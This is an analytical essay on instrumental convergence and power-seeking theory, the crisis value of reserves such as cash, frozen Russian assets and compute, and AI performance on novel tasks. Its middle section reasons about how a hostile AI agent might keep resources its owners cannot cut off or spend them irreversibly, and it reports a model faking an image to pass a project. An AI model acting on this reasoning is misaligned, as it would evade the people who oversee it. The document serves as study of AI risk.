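The easily pleased agent wants to eliminate the one bad outcome, and the demanding agent wants the highest chance of the one good outcome. If an agent values the outcomes at 1, m and 0, the two positions are equally good when (1 + m)/2 = (3 + m)/5, which gives m = 1/3. A higher m favors eliminating an outcome. An observer who knew that the three values came independently from the same uniform distribution could therefore expect two agents in three to prefer eliminating an outcome. Without some knowledge of how agents' values are distributed, neither position is more powerful.

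The gap matters less for agents with near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal. Nobody will have exactly this power, but the value of a position changes smoothly as its lotteries change, so an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is in nearly as good a position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest have no hope of coming close to such power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet life.

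### Counting goals

An older and better-known theorem is meant to rank positions by how many goals favour them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that moves between a finite number of situations and receives a reward in each. They measure the agent's power in a situation by averaging, over many possible reward functions, the best reward it could get from there on. Suppose rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent cares about the long run. An agent stuck in one situation for ever has a power of 1/2. One that can settle in either of two has 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. With a choice of three it has 3/4, and with nine, 9/10.

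Turner and colleagues prove that if one situation offers a copy of the options in another, plus some more, it gives the agent at least as much power under most reward functions. To define "most", they take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the situations in every possible way. For each shuffle that favours the situation with fewer options, swapping the rewards of the matching situations produces a shuffle that favours the one with more, so the shuffles favouring fewer options never outnumber those favouring more.

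"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring, as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on a single final screen, while a player who stays alive can end up in thousands of other places. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of assigning long-run rewards, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

Turner and colleagues prove this only for agents that behave optimally in finite environments that they can fully observe, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also acknowledge that some shuffles of the rewards may be more likely than others. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this second point seriously weakens their case. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at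 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers turns this person into a robber, but that doesn't show they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the available options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favor crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the options are divided up. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a network of harmless situations that the agent can never leave, such as counting one sheep or another. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions would favour going there, and an engineer could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see all the situations in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of situations is not a good guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown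 is undermined too.

Thorstad's other objections concern what the theorem could prove about danger from AI. He argues that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity, and that agents do not pursue everything that would help them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes a similar distinction between what it would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might well help him, but he would rather have the time that becoming one would take. If power just means being able to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, it is trivially useful to everyone, in the same sense as free birthday candles. Universal options can be just as trivial, because anything an owner can ignore without loss qualifies as one. Knowing that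 a holding is a universal option therefore isn't enough to tell how much it will help.

Gallow finds that agents with randomly drawn desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and lead to more choices later. Suppose that an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days and the game ends when it takes one. The chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so nine times in ten it waits. The same tendency can favour danger over safety. Gallow also considers an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The agent is more likely to play, because stopping safely at the start is one ending, while playing leads to many different endings, one of which it probably likes better. When desires are random, dying is on average no worse than any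 other ending.

### From unknown goals to unknown states

We can apply these results to surprises by assuming that the agent's goal is fixed and that the state determines how well each action serves it. Each state then assigns a value to every item on the menu, as a utility function does in Tarsney's framework. Kreps's approach treats states as possible future preferences for the same reason.

The inclusion result carries over in full and becomes stronger in one respect. Tarsney's agent knows its goal when it chooses a position, so it is indifferent to extra items if its favourite is on both menus. An agent that is waiting to learn the state doesn't know which item will be its favourite. Suppose one of three actions, each equally likely, will turn out to be worth 1 and the others nothing. A menu of all three has an expected value of 1 and a menu of two has an expected value of 2/3, so the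 agent will prefer the larger menu if the menus are otherwise equal.

Interiority applies only in part when some states are unlisted. Tarsney's agent has a complete diagram of its choices and the chance events that could follow, with a probability for each event. An unforeseen contingency is a branch missing from the diagram. Money might help with every outcome on the branches the agent has drawn but not on the missing one.

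The results that rely on relabelling or shuffling an agent's goals do not carry over to states of the world without a further assumption. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has some reason to treat every shuffle of them alike. But states depend on the weather, markets and other people, and they have patterns that shuffling destroys. For example, several assets may lose their value at once, or an opponent may choose the state that is worst for the agent's available options. We therefore can't work out how likely a reserve is to help just by counting the conceivable states in which it would.

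The difficulty with ranking positions carries over to states nobody has listed. The power to eliminate an outcome is like insurance against a single disaster, and the power to boost one is like a larger stake in a single success. Suppose that with probability q only one outcome is good, and that otherwise only one is bad. If the agent learns which state it is in before it acts, eliminating is worth 1 − q/2 and boosting is worth 4/5 − q/5, so eliminating is better when q is below 2/3. For unlisted states, the agent has no value for q. It can still rank a menu against part of that menu, but it cannot tell whether eliminating or boosting will serve it better.

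### When a larger menu is worse

The part that carries over completely still depends on an action being worth the same whatever other actions are available. The omelette, for example, has to be as good, as cheap and as quick to make in a kitchen with lentils as in one without them.

Keeping most options open uses up resources, so an agent that keeps one usually gives up something else it could have done. If an agent with 100 units spends 5 of them on access to a new tool, it can no longer do everything it could have done with 100 units. In a state where the tool is useless, its remaining units convert into 114 instead of 120. The tool could still leave the agent better off in every state, but only if it made up for the 5 units in each one, and nobody can check this for states that are not on the list. Even an option that uses no units takes time to consider, and Gallow points out that it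 can be rational to want to choose from a short, curated list. How large a reserve is worth keeping depends on how likely the different states are, so a dominance argument cannot settle it.

Other people may also react to the options someone has, even before that person uses any of them. Gallow notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Tarsney gives a case without this conflict, in which friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and no one's power reduces anyone else's. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person's power to get an outcome depends partly on others being unable to prevent it, so they have a reason to resist when that person gains options. Sometimes a person even does better by giving up options, because others can then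 rely on what that person will do.

An option also has to be available when the agent needs it. A cook with money can order lentils, but if they arrive tomorrow, the cook can't use them tonight. An agent may have far fewer options when a response is due than it would with more time.

Finally, an event can take away the options themselves. This doesn't affect the comparison if everyone loses them alike, but a large, flexible holding can be more exposed than a small, specific one. Suppose one person buys a sack of flour and another keeps the same money in the bank, where it could buy the flour or many other things. In every state that either of them has thought of, the saver can do everything the buyer can. But if the bank closes, which neither of them has thought of, the saver can't get the money and only the buyer can bake bread.

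## Do money, compute and other resources keep their use in a crisis?

A saver whose bank has closed still owns the money but can't buy flour with it. A resource is fungible only while someone is willing to sell what its owner needs, a market connects them, the goods can reach the buyer, and the law allows the exchange. The crises that people save for can also remove these conditions, so the claim that flexible resources will let people respond needs evidence from real crises.

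### Cash in the spring of 2020

The best evidence that reserves help in a crisis comes from the first weeks of COVID-19, when many firms suddenly could not produce or sell. Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz (2020), in *How Valuable Is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?*, studied 1,857 firms listed in the United States, excluding financial firms and utilities. They counted a firm as more flexible if it had more cash, less short-term debt and less long-term debt at the end of 2019, each as a share of its assets. They examined how far each firm's share price fell between 3 February and 23 March 2020. They compared firms in the same industry and adjusted for size, profitability, sensitivity to the wider market and how easily a firm could cut its costs.

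Share prices fell by 37.8% on average, on the study's logarithmic scale. Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared a flexible firm, at the 75th percentile for cash and the 25th for both kinds of debt, with a firm in the opposite position. The flexible firm's shares fell by 9.7 percentage points less, which is 26% of the average fall. Two other ways of measuring debt gave gaps of 8.0 and 9.5 points. At the end of August, after a strong recovery in the market, the most flexible firms were still 9.9% ahead of the rest.

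Cash helps because a firm without it has to raise money at a bad moment. Suppose a firm has fixed costs of 10 a month and loses all its revenue for six months, so it needs 60. If it has only 20 in cash and must sell equipment at half the normal price, it gives up equipment worth 80 to cover the remaining 40. A firm with 60 in cash keeps its equipment. In the industries most exposed to social distancing, Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for cash was worth a further 7.3 to 9.0 points, depending on how they classified exposure.

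Debt makes shares riskier even if flexibility is worthless, so indebted firms' shares might have fallen further for that reason alone. If a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 50, a 30% fall in the value of its assets takes its shares from 50 to 20, a fall of 60%. With no debt, the shares would fall by only 30%. But by the same arithmetic, indebted firms should gain more when prices recover, and the gap did not close. The added risk from debt also does not easily explain why the extra benefit in exposed industries came from cash and not from low debt. In those industries, firms with more cash also had better operating profits in the first half of 2020, so the result does not depend entirely on investors' beliefs.

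The study supports the argument for adapting because cash helped firms in a crisis they had apparently not prepared for. Fahlenbrach and colleagues see no reason to think that firms had arranged their finances at the end of 2019 with a pandemic in mind. But the shock mostly removed revenue. Landlords, suppliers and employees still took dollars, the courts still enforced contracts, and the government provided a large stimulus package. The study therefore measures the value of cash in a crisis where it could still buy what firms needed. It also leaves out the yearly cost of holding the cash.

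### When the owner loses access

Russia's central bank lost the use of about half its reserves at the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's gold reserves surpass $400bn for the first time* (2026). The European Union and the G7 countries froze around €260 billion, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). About €210 billion of this is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for other institutions. The central bank says the loss began on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion.

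At first the freeze depended on sanctions that all EU member states had to renew every six months, so a single government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU gave it a separate legal basis, so the assets will stay frozen even if the sanctions lapse (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the European Union, 2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the assets to Russia's central bank. The Council describes the ban as temporary, but says it should end only when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy.

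Russia still legally owns the reserves, but under the regulation it does not own the cash that builds up at Euroclear as the bonds mature. Euroclear sends most of what it earns on that cash to the EU, which uses it to support Ukraine. By August 2026 it had made five payments totaling €8 billion, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026). In November the European Commission proposed a new loan to Ukraine of up to €45 billion and reserved the right to use the frozen assets to repay it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens 'Painful Response' If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026).

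Russia has not regained access to its frozen reserves by suing in its own courts. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank about €200 billion in damages, and a higher court rejected Euroclear's appeal in October 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Eingefrorene Reserven*, the judgment does not lift the EU's restrictions.

The freeze did not stop Russia from fighting. The Council attributes Russia's strong growth since 2022 largely to military spending, and says growth slowed markedly only in 2025. Russia kept earning money from exports after it lost access to much of its savings, so an agent with a steady income may need its reserve less than the reserve's size suggests.

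Suppose that in the example with 100 units of resources, there is a one-in-ten chance that the holder cannot use its reserve when it learns the state, and so gets nothing. The value of the reserve then falls from 120 to 0.9 × 120 = 108. Committing is still worth 30 + 120p, where p is the probability of picking the right state, so break-even foresight falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Each further percentage point of risk lowers it by one more point. At a risk of about 42%, a reserve is worth no more than a blind guess, which yields 70 on average.

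Losing access to a reserve does more damage than getting news late, because an agent whose reserve is frozen has nothing to convert. A one-in-ten chance of late news lowers break-even foresight only to about 0.72.

The calculation assumes that the freeze is equally likely in every state and that it spares committed investments. If the reserve fails only in states where a good response is worth twice as much as usual, a one-in-ten risk reduces its value by 24 instead of 12. Russia was in a similar position, because the war that made money more valuable to it also caused the freeze. But a crisis can destroy commitments too. If the same one-in-ten event wipes out both the reserve and the early investment, both lose a tenth of their value and break-even foresight returns to 0.75. The choice therefore depends on how much more exposed the reserve is than the alternative.

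### When everyone needs the same thing

A reserve can buy very little in a crisis, even with no restrictions on its use. Suppose ten hospitals each save enough money for one ventilator, but only five ventilators are for sale when an epidemic starts. Each hospital's plan would work if the others didn't need a ventilator, but when all ten try to buy one, the price rises until half of them drop out. Anyone who values a reserve at today's prices is assuming that few others will want to spend theirs at the same time.

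Sellers have the opposite problem. The likeliest buyers for a hotel are other hotel companies, and an epidemic empties their hotels too. An owner who needs cash then has to sell at a low price, which economists call a fire sale. Land, buildings and machines are therefore poor reserves, even if they sell for a good price in normal times. Fahlenbrach and colleagues treat selling assets as an expensive last resort for this reason, although they do not measure the discounts that sellers accepted in 2020.

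When demand for a resource rises everywhere at once, a newcomer with cash can compete only for the supply that others have not already secured. The market for memory chips in 2026 is an example. AI data centres need a lot of DRAM, the working memory of a computer, and of NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply contracts take up about half of the memory industry's available capacity, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*, and some large cloud companies have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031.

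Average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for flash in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), so a fixed sum bought about 68% as much DRAM as before and 61% as much flash. If the price of whatever the holder needs rose by 47% in every state, the holder's 120 would buy only what about 82 did before, and break-even foresight would be about 0.43. A buyer who had fixed a price beforehand would avoid this loss.

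Extra money can't fix the shortage soon, because new factories take years to build. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and even then it expects the new capacity to go first to AI and server customers, who bring memory makers higher margins. Events also surprised forecasters. In August 2026 IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 7% more in 2027, and by December it expected 16.5%. A long supply contract commits the buyer and would have been a burden if demand for AI had collapsed, but as things turned out it was worth more than the same amount of cash.

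Buyers with the least to spend lose the most. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). IDC also forecasts that shipments of all phones will fall 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, against 3% in the United States. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects a global decline about half the size of IDC's forecast, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

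A shortage may increase the lead of an agent with much more money than everyone else, because it can outbid them. This helps the argument for adapting, but only where supplies are still for sale. If rivals have already signed contracts for half the output, the richest buyer has to persuade them to give some of it up, and they may refuse at any price if they need it to survive.

### When someone else controls the resource

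Other people usually control the resources an AI agent uses. It runs on chips in a company's data centre, with electricity that another company may supply, and it spends money through accounts that people opened. Its access can therefore be cut off, just as Russia's central bank could order Euroclear to sell bonds only until the law required Euroclear to stop.

Computing power is harder to save than money. Nobody can save an unused hour of a chip's time for next week, but an agent can keep the chip itself, the money to rent one, or someone's promise to provide one later. The chip needs electricity and a building, renting means competing with other buyers, and the promise is only as reliable as the person who made it. In the 2020 data, firms with larger unused credit lines, which are a bank's promise to lend, did not do measurably better in the collapse, although Fahlenbrach and colleagues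 had figures for only about two-thirds of their sample. This does not prove that promises are useless in a crisis, but it suggests that a right to borrow cash is not equivalent to holding it.

The owners of a data centre have most reason to cut off an AI agent when it acts against them. An agent that was helping them could expect to keep its computing power through a flood, a market crash or a change in the law, as long as they could still pay for it, but one in conflict with them would risk losing it for that reason. So the case for relying on flexible resources is weaker for the hostile AI that people worry about than for a helpful one, unless the hostile AI has found resources that its owners cannot reach.

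Owners do not always use their power to cut something off, however. They have to notice the problem in time and be willing to accept the losses. Holding Russia's assets has cost Euroclear little compared with what they earn. Euroclear reported in October 2026 that sanctions and Russian countermeasures had cost it €27 million in lost income and €233 million in direct costs, while the assets had generated €3.6 billion, according to Kyiv Independent. A company that earned most of its revenue from an AI agent would give up far more by switching it off, as would a hospital or a power grid that could no longer run without one.

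An agent that expects to lose its reserve has a reason to spend it early. In the example, once the chance of losing access exceeds about 42%, committing to a state at random is worth more on average than waiting, as long as nobody can undo the commitment. An agent may therefore have a reason to act irreversibly when someone else controls its reserve, even though the reserve is meant to let it wait.

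### Spreading reserves and holding them yourself

A sensible agent would probably hold several kinds of resource and keep some of them under its own physical control. Suppose it splits its 100 units equally between two kinds of reserve, each with a one-in-ten chance of being unusable. If the two fail independently, it can use both 81% of the time, one 18% of the time and neither 1% of the time. The average is 0.81 × 120 + 0.18 × 60 = 108, the same as before, but the chance of total loss falls from 10% to 1%. For an agent that needs to survive, this may matter more than the average.

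Holding two kinds of resource does not protect an agent from an event that disables both. An agent that rents computers from two cloud companies can keep working if one of them has a fire, but a law that applies to both can cut it off from each on the same day. Reserves that look different may depend on the same government, bank or power line. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found some evidence that, in 2020, firms active in both hard-hit and less affected industries did better than hard-hit firms with a single line of business. Diversifying helped because the pandemic hurt some industries less than others, and the firms could not have known beforehand which ones.

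Russia's gold is a good test of physical control, because the EU could freeze Russian securities in Brussels but not gold that Russia held itself. Bloomberg calculates in *Russia gains $216 billion in gold rally, replacing lost assets* that the gold's value rose by more than $216 billion between February 2022 and early 2026. That gain is comparable to the reserves frozen in Europe, so on paper Russia recovered most of what it had lost. Gold grew from 21% of Russia's total reserves before the war to 43%.

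Much of this was luck. The price of gold rose by about 65% in 2025, its strongest year since 1979, according to Investor.bg's *Русия е спечелила 216 млрд. долара от поскъпването на златото*. Had the price fallen, Russia would still have had full control of its gold, but the gold would have been worth less. The gold is also hard to sell in large amounts. The London Bullion Market Association, whose members dominate the world's largest over-the-counter gold market, has not accepted Russian gold since 2022. In Asia, the central bank would have to compete with sanctioned Russian mining companies that have few other places to sell.

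Russia's central bank sold gold for ten months in a row up to September 2026 to help finance a budget deficit, reducing its holdings by about 62 tonnes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Gold Reserves Fall to Lowest Since 2019 as Budget Deficit Widens* (2026). At the bank's July valuation, the gold sold was worth about $8 billion, or roughly a thirtieth of the reserves frozen in the EU. The bank may not have wanted to sell more, so we can't infer from these sales how much it could have sold.

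The gold's usefulness to Russia also depended on who bought it. Kitco News' *Russia's central bank sold 44 tonnes of gold in the first half* (2026) quotes one analyst who thought most of it had gone to Russian banks and another who said the central bank had exchanged some for yuan. Selling gold to a Russian bank for roubles helps to pay soldiers and pensions, but it does not bring in the foreign currency Russia would need to buy machinery abroad. Paying for such imports is one of the main reasons for holding foreign reserves.

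In the example, a reserve that nobody can freeze but that always converts at a 10% discount is worth 108, the same as an ordinary reserve with a one-in-ten chance of being unusable. Holding a resource oneself is therefore better on average when the discount is smaller than the chance of losing access that it removes. An agent that fears a total loss would accept a larger discount.

Physical control also depends on where the resource is. The EU's regulation refers to Russia's seizure, confiscation and forced sale of European investors' assets. Those investors owned factories and offices, not claims on a distant depository, but the buildings were in Russia. Similarly, if an AI system somehow owned its data centre outright, the building would still be in some country and connected to a power grid.

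The agent must choose its mix of reserves before the crisis, so it has to judge which reserves might fail and which might fail together. Russia had been accumulating gold since 2007, so it had something to sell after the freeze. Even an agent that tries to do without forecasts has to make this judgment, though it is easier to guess that a foreign government might freeze an account than to predict when or why.

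Sometimes people can also restore a resource's use after a crisis has taken it away. In November 2026 the governor of the Bank of Russia, Elvira Nabiullina, said that Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, according to Xinhua. One method was to issue substitute bonds, which replace securities that investors can no longer reach. The recovery took more than four years, and Nabiullina has an interest in presenting it as a success. But the investors had no such bonds when the freeze began, so somebody had to work out the solution afterwards.

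## Does general intelligence work in situations nobody prepared it for?

Russian investors got their frozen assets back partly because someone devised substitute bonds after the freeze. Anyone who holds a reserve relies on this kind of problem-solving, which, according to the argument for adapting, comes from general capability. But any capability can only be so general, and this limit is mathematical.

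### No method is best everywhere

David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two methods of searching for the best option do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for methods that learn from examples.

Suppose that each of three days will be wet or dry, and a farmer has to predict the third day after seeing the first two. One rule predicts the same weather as on the second day, and another predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences, and each rule is right in four of them. Every other rule is also right in four, or in four on average if it tosses a coin. Now suppose that the weather changes at most once in the three days, which removes wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-dry. The rule that predicts no change is right in four of the remaining six sequences, and the rule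 that predicts a change is right in two.

General capability therefore depends on the world having regularities and on the agent expecting roughly the right ones. The theorems do not show that such capability is impossible, because they average over all conceivable problems. Most of the weight in that average goes to problems without patterns, in which nobody can learn anything, and the real world does not seem to be like that.

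The limit matters less when a surprise is a new combination of familiar things. An agent that understands floods and banks has a good chance of coping with a flood that closes the banks. An event that breaks one of the regularities the agent learned from is much harder to cope with, because the agent's experience now misleads it.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) built an assumption about regularity into a measure of intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π by

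Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent expects to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An agent that earns full reward in one environment with a 10-bit program adds about 0.00098 (1/1,024) to its score. Full reward in 500 environments with 20-bit programs would add about half as much.

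This avoids the no-free-lunch result, because an agent can score highly without doing well on patternless problems. But nobody can compute K exactly, and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitably contrived language, almost any simple agent can score close to the maximum, and the agent that is ideal under another language can score close to the minimum. Legg and Hutter's measure makes the idea of generality precise, but someone still has to judge which environments are likely.

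### Does getting better at one thing make an agent worse at another?

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel draws a stronger conclusion from limits like these in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He compares intelligence to biological fitness. Species adapt to particular niches, the niches change, and no species is best everywhere. Similarly, a mind that becomes more intelligent at one thing often becomes worse at something else. Hoel expects many specialised machine intelligences instead of one that outdoes humans at everything.

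The weather example shows how an agent can still become better at every problem it actually meets. The rule that predicts no change is right in four of the six sequences where the weather changes at most once, and wrong in both of the sequences that never happen, so it does worse than guessing only on sequences that never come up. A trade-off between useful skills is more likely when the mind has a fixed size, as an animal's brain does. Developers can give an AI system more computing power and training, so it can gain one skill without giving up another.

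Recent systems have improved at many things at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several broad measures around when developers released the first reasoning models in 2024, though few of the tests went beyond programming and mathematics.

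Hoel's trade-off can still appear in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%, but it gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Superhuman Go programs have also lost to amateurs who steered them into unusual positions. An agent that has given up skill at handling rare situations is worse off only when one occurs, which is when someone relying on adaptation needs that skill.

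### Long tasks and old ciphers

Several tests from late 2026 show how AI systems handle tasks they have not seen before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled people if the model completes it half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, its earlier tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were still difficult for strong models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more open-ended tasks, and found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

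The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the number of hours estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ in speed, and a systematic error as large as the spread between them would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

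A long task can consist of many familiar steps, and in METR's checkable tasks someone else has already decided what counts as success. AI models did worse when they had to decide this themselves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent facing an unforeseen event has to start with this kind of judgement, because nobody has told it which problem to solve.

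Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that models manage much shorter tasks in work inside companies than METR's chart implies. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam's explanation is that real work is messy, while tests favour tasks that a computer can mark.

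Historical ciphers are a better test of novelty because nobody knew the answers, so the models could not have memorised them. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) reports that people using general-purpose models solved dozens of them in the autumn of 2026. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

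The developers did not need to build a separate cipher machine for this, which is what general capability should mean in practice. But ciphers suit AI unusually well. Clerks made them by methods historians partly understand, the whole message was there from the start, and a wrong key produces gibberish, so the solver could test as many guesses as it needed. People can rarely tell so clearly whether their response to an emergency has worked.

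### Work for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. People took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the newer model reached 41.3% by November, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The completion rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, on work too varied for a narrow skill to complete much of it.

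Some of the improvement came from resources and supporting software. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back until it approved them or the budget ran out. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models $50. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, thinks this loop turned extra spending into better work. That supports the argument for adapting, which depends on combining capability with resources.

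The agents were weak at noticing their own failures. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, but its 3D model was flawed, and a judge had to open the model to find out. In a crisis, an agent with this weakness could mistake a failed attempt for a solution and stop looking for a better one.

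新智元 also notes that programming tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but that this pattern does not hold on the index. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar it will be to a machine.

Each project was new to the agents, but it belonged to an established trade and came with a client's brief. Staff at the research group Epoch AI tried something closer to an ordinary job by giving models some of the staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard expected of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

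### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing unforeseen situations directly. The agent enters a small game and has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) introduced the test and designed the games to require only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, and no language. People could solve all of the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

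The score depends on efficiency as well as success. On each level, credit falls with the square of the ratio of the agent's actions to the human benchmark, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Solving a game by blind trial and error therefore earns very little.

Early results showed that preparation can easily be mistaken for generality. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that one model with a hand-built support system scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Models have since improved so much that these results are out of date. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it made up, which it used to keep track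 of the game and plan its moves.

Scores still depend heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while another, a provider adapter, also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. The September figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the rest are December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
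|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%. The gaps in the table suggest that much of the models' shortfall came from forgetting what they had learned about the game. That is a problem for an agent handling a months-long crisis, but engineers can fix it without improving the model's reasoning.

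ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives good evidence that general-purpose systems can discover unstated rules and goals, an ability the ciphers and freelance projects do not test. But its games are closed worlds where a solution always exists, a player needs only a few kinds of action, and a mistake wastes a few moves. ASCII reports that ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score proof of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

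### Thinking and finding out

To adapt to a new situation, an agent has to work out a response, and it may also need facts that nobody has. Hoel points out that intelligence alone can't solve a problem when there is too little data about it.

Suppose one of 1,024 barrels of cooking oil is contaminated, and a laboratory can test a mixture of samples from any number of barrels but needs a week for each test. Testing the barrels one by one could take 1,023 weeks. A cleverer investigator tests a mixture of samples from half the barrels to find out which half contains the bad one, then repeats this with that half. This takes ten weeks, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one barrel.

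No investigator, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the one bad barrel among 1,024 with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine results can form only 512 different patterns. With enough money to run ten tests at once, though, the investigator can number the barrels in binary and have each test include the barrels with a 1 in a particular position. The pattern of results gives the bad barrel's number after one week instead of ten. Neither money nor intelligence can eliminate the remaining week unless someone finds a faster test.

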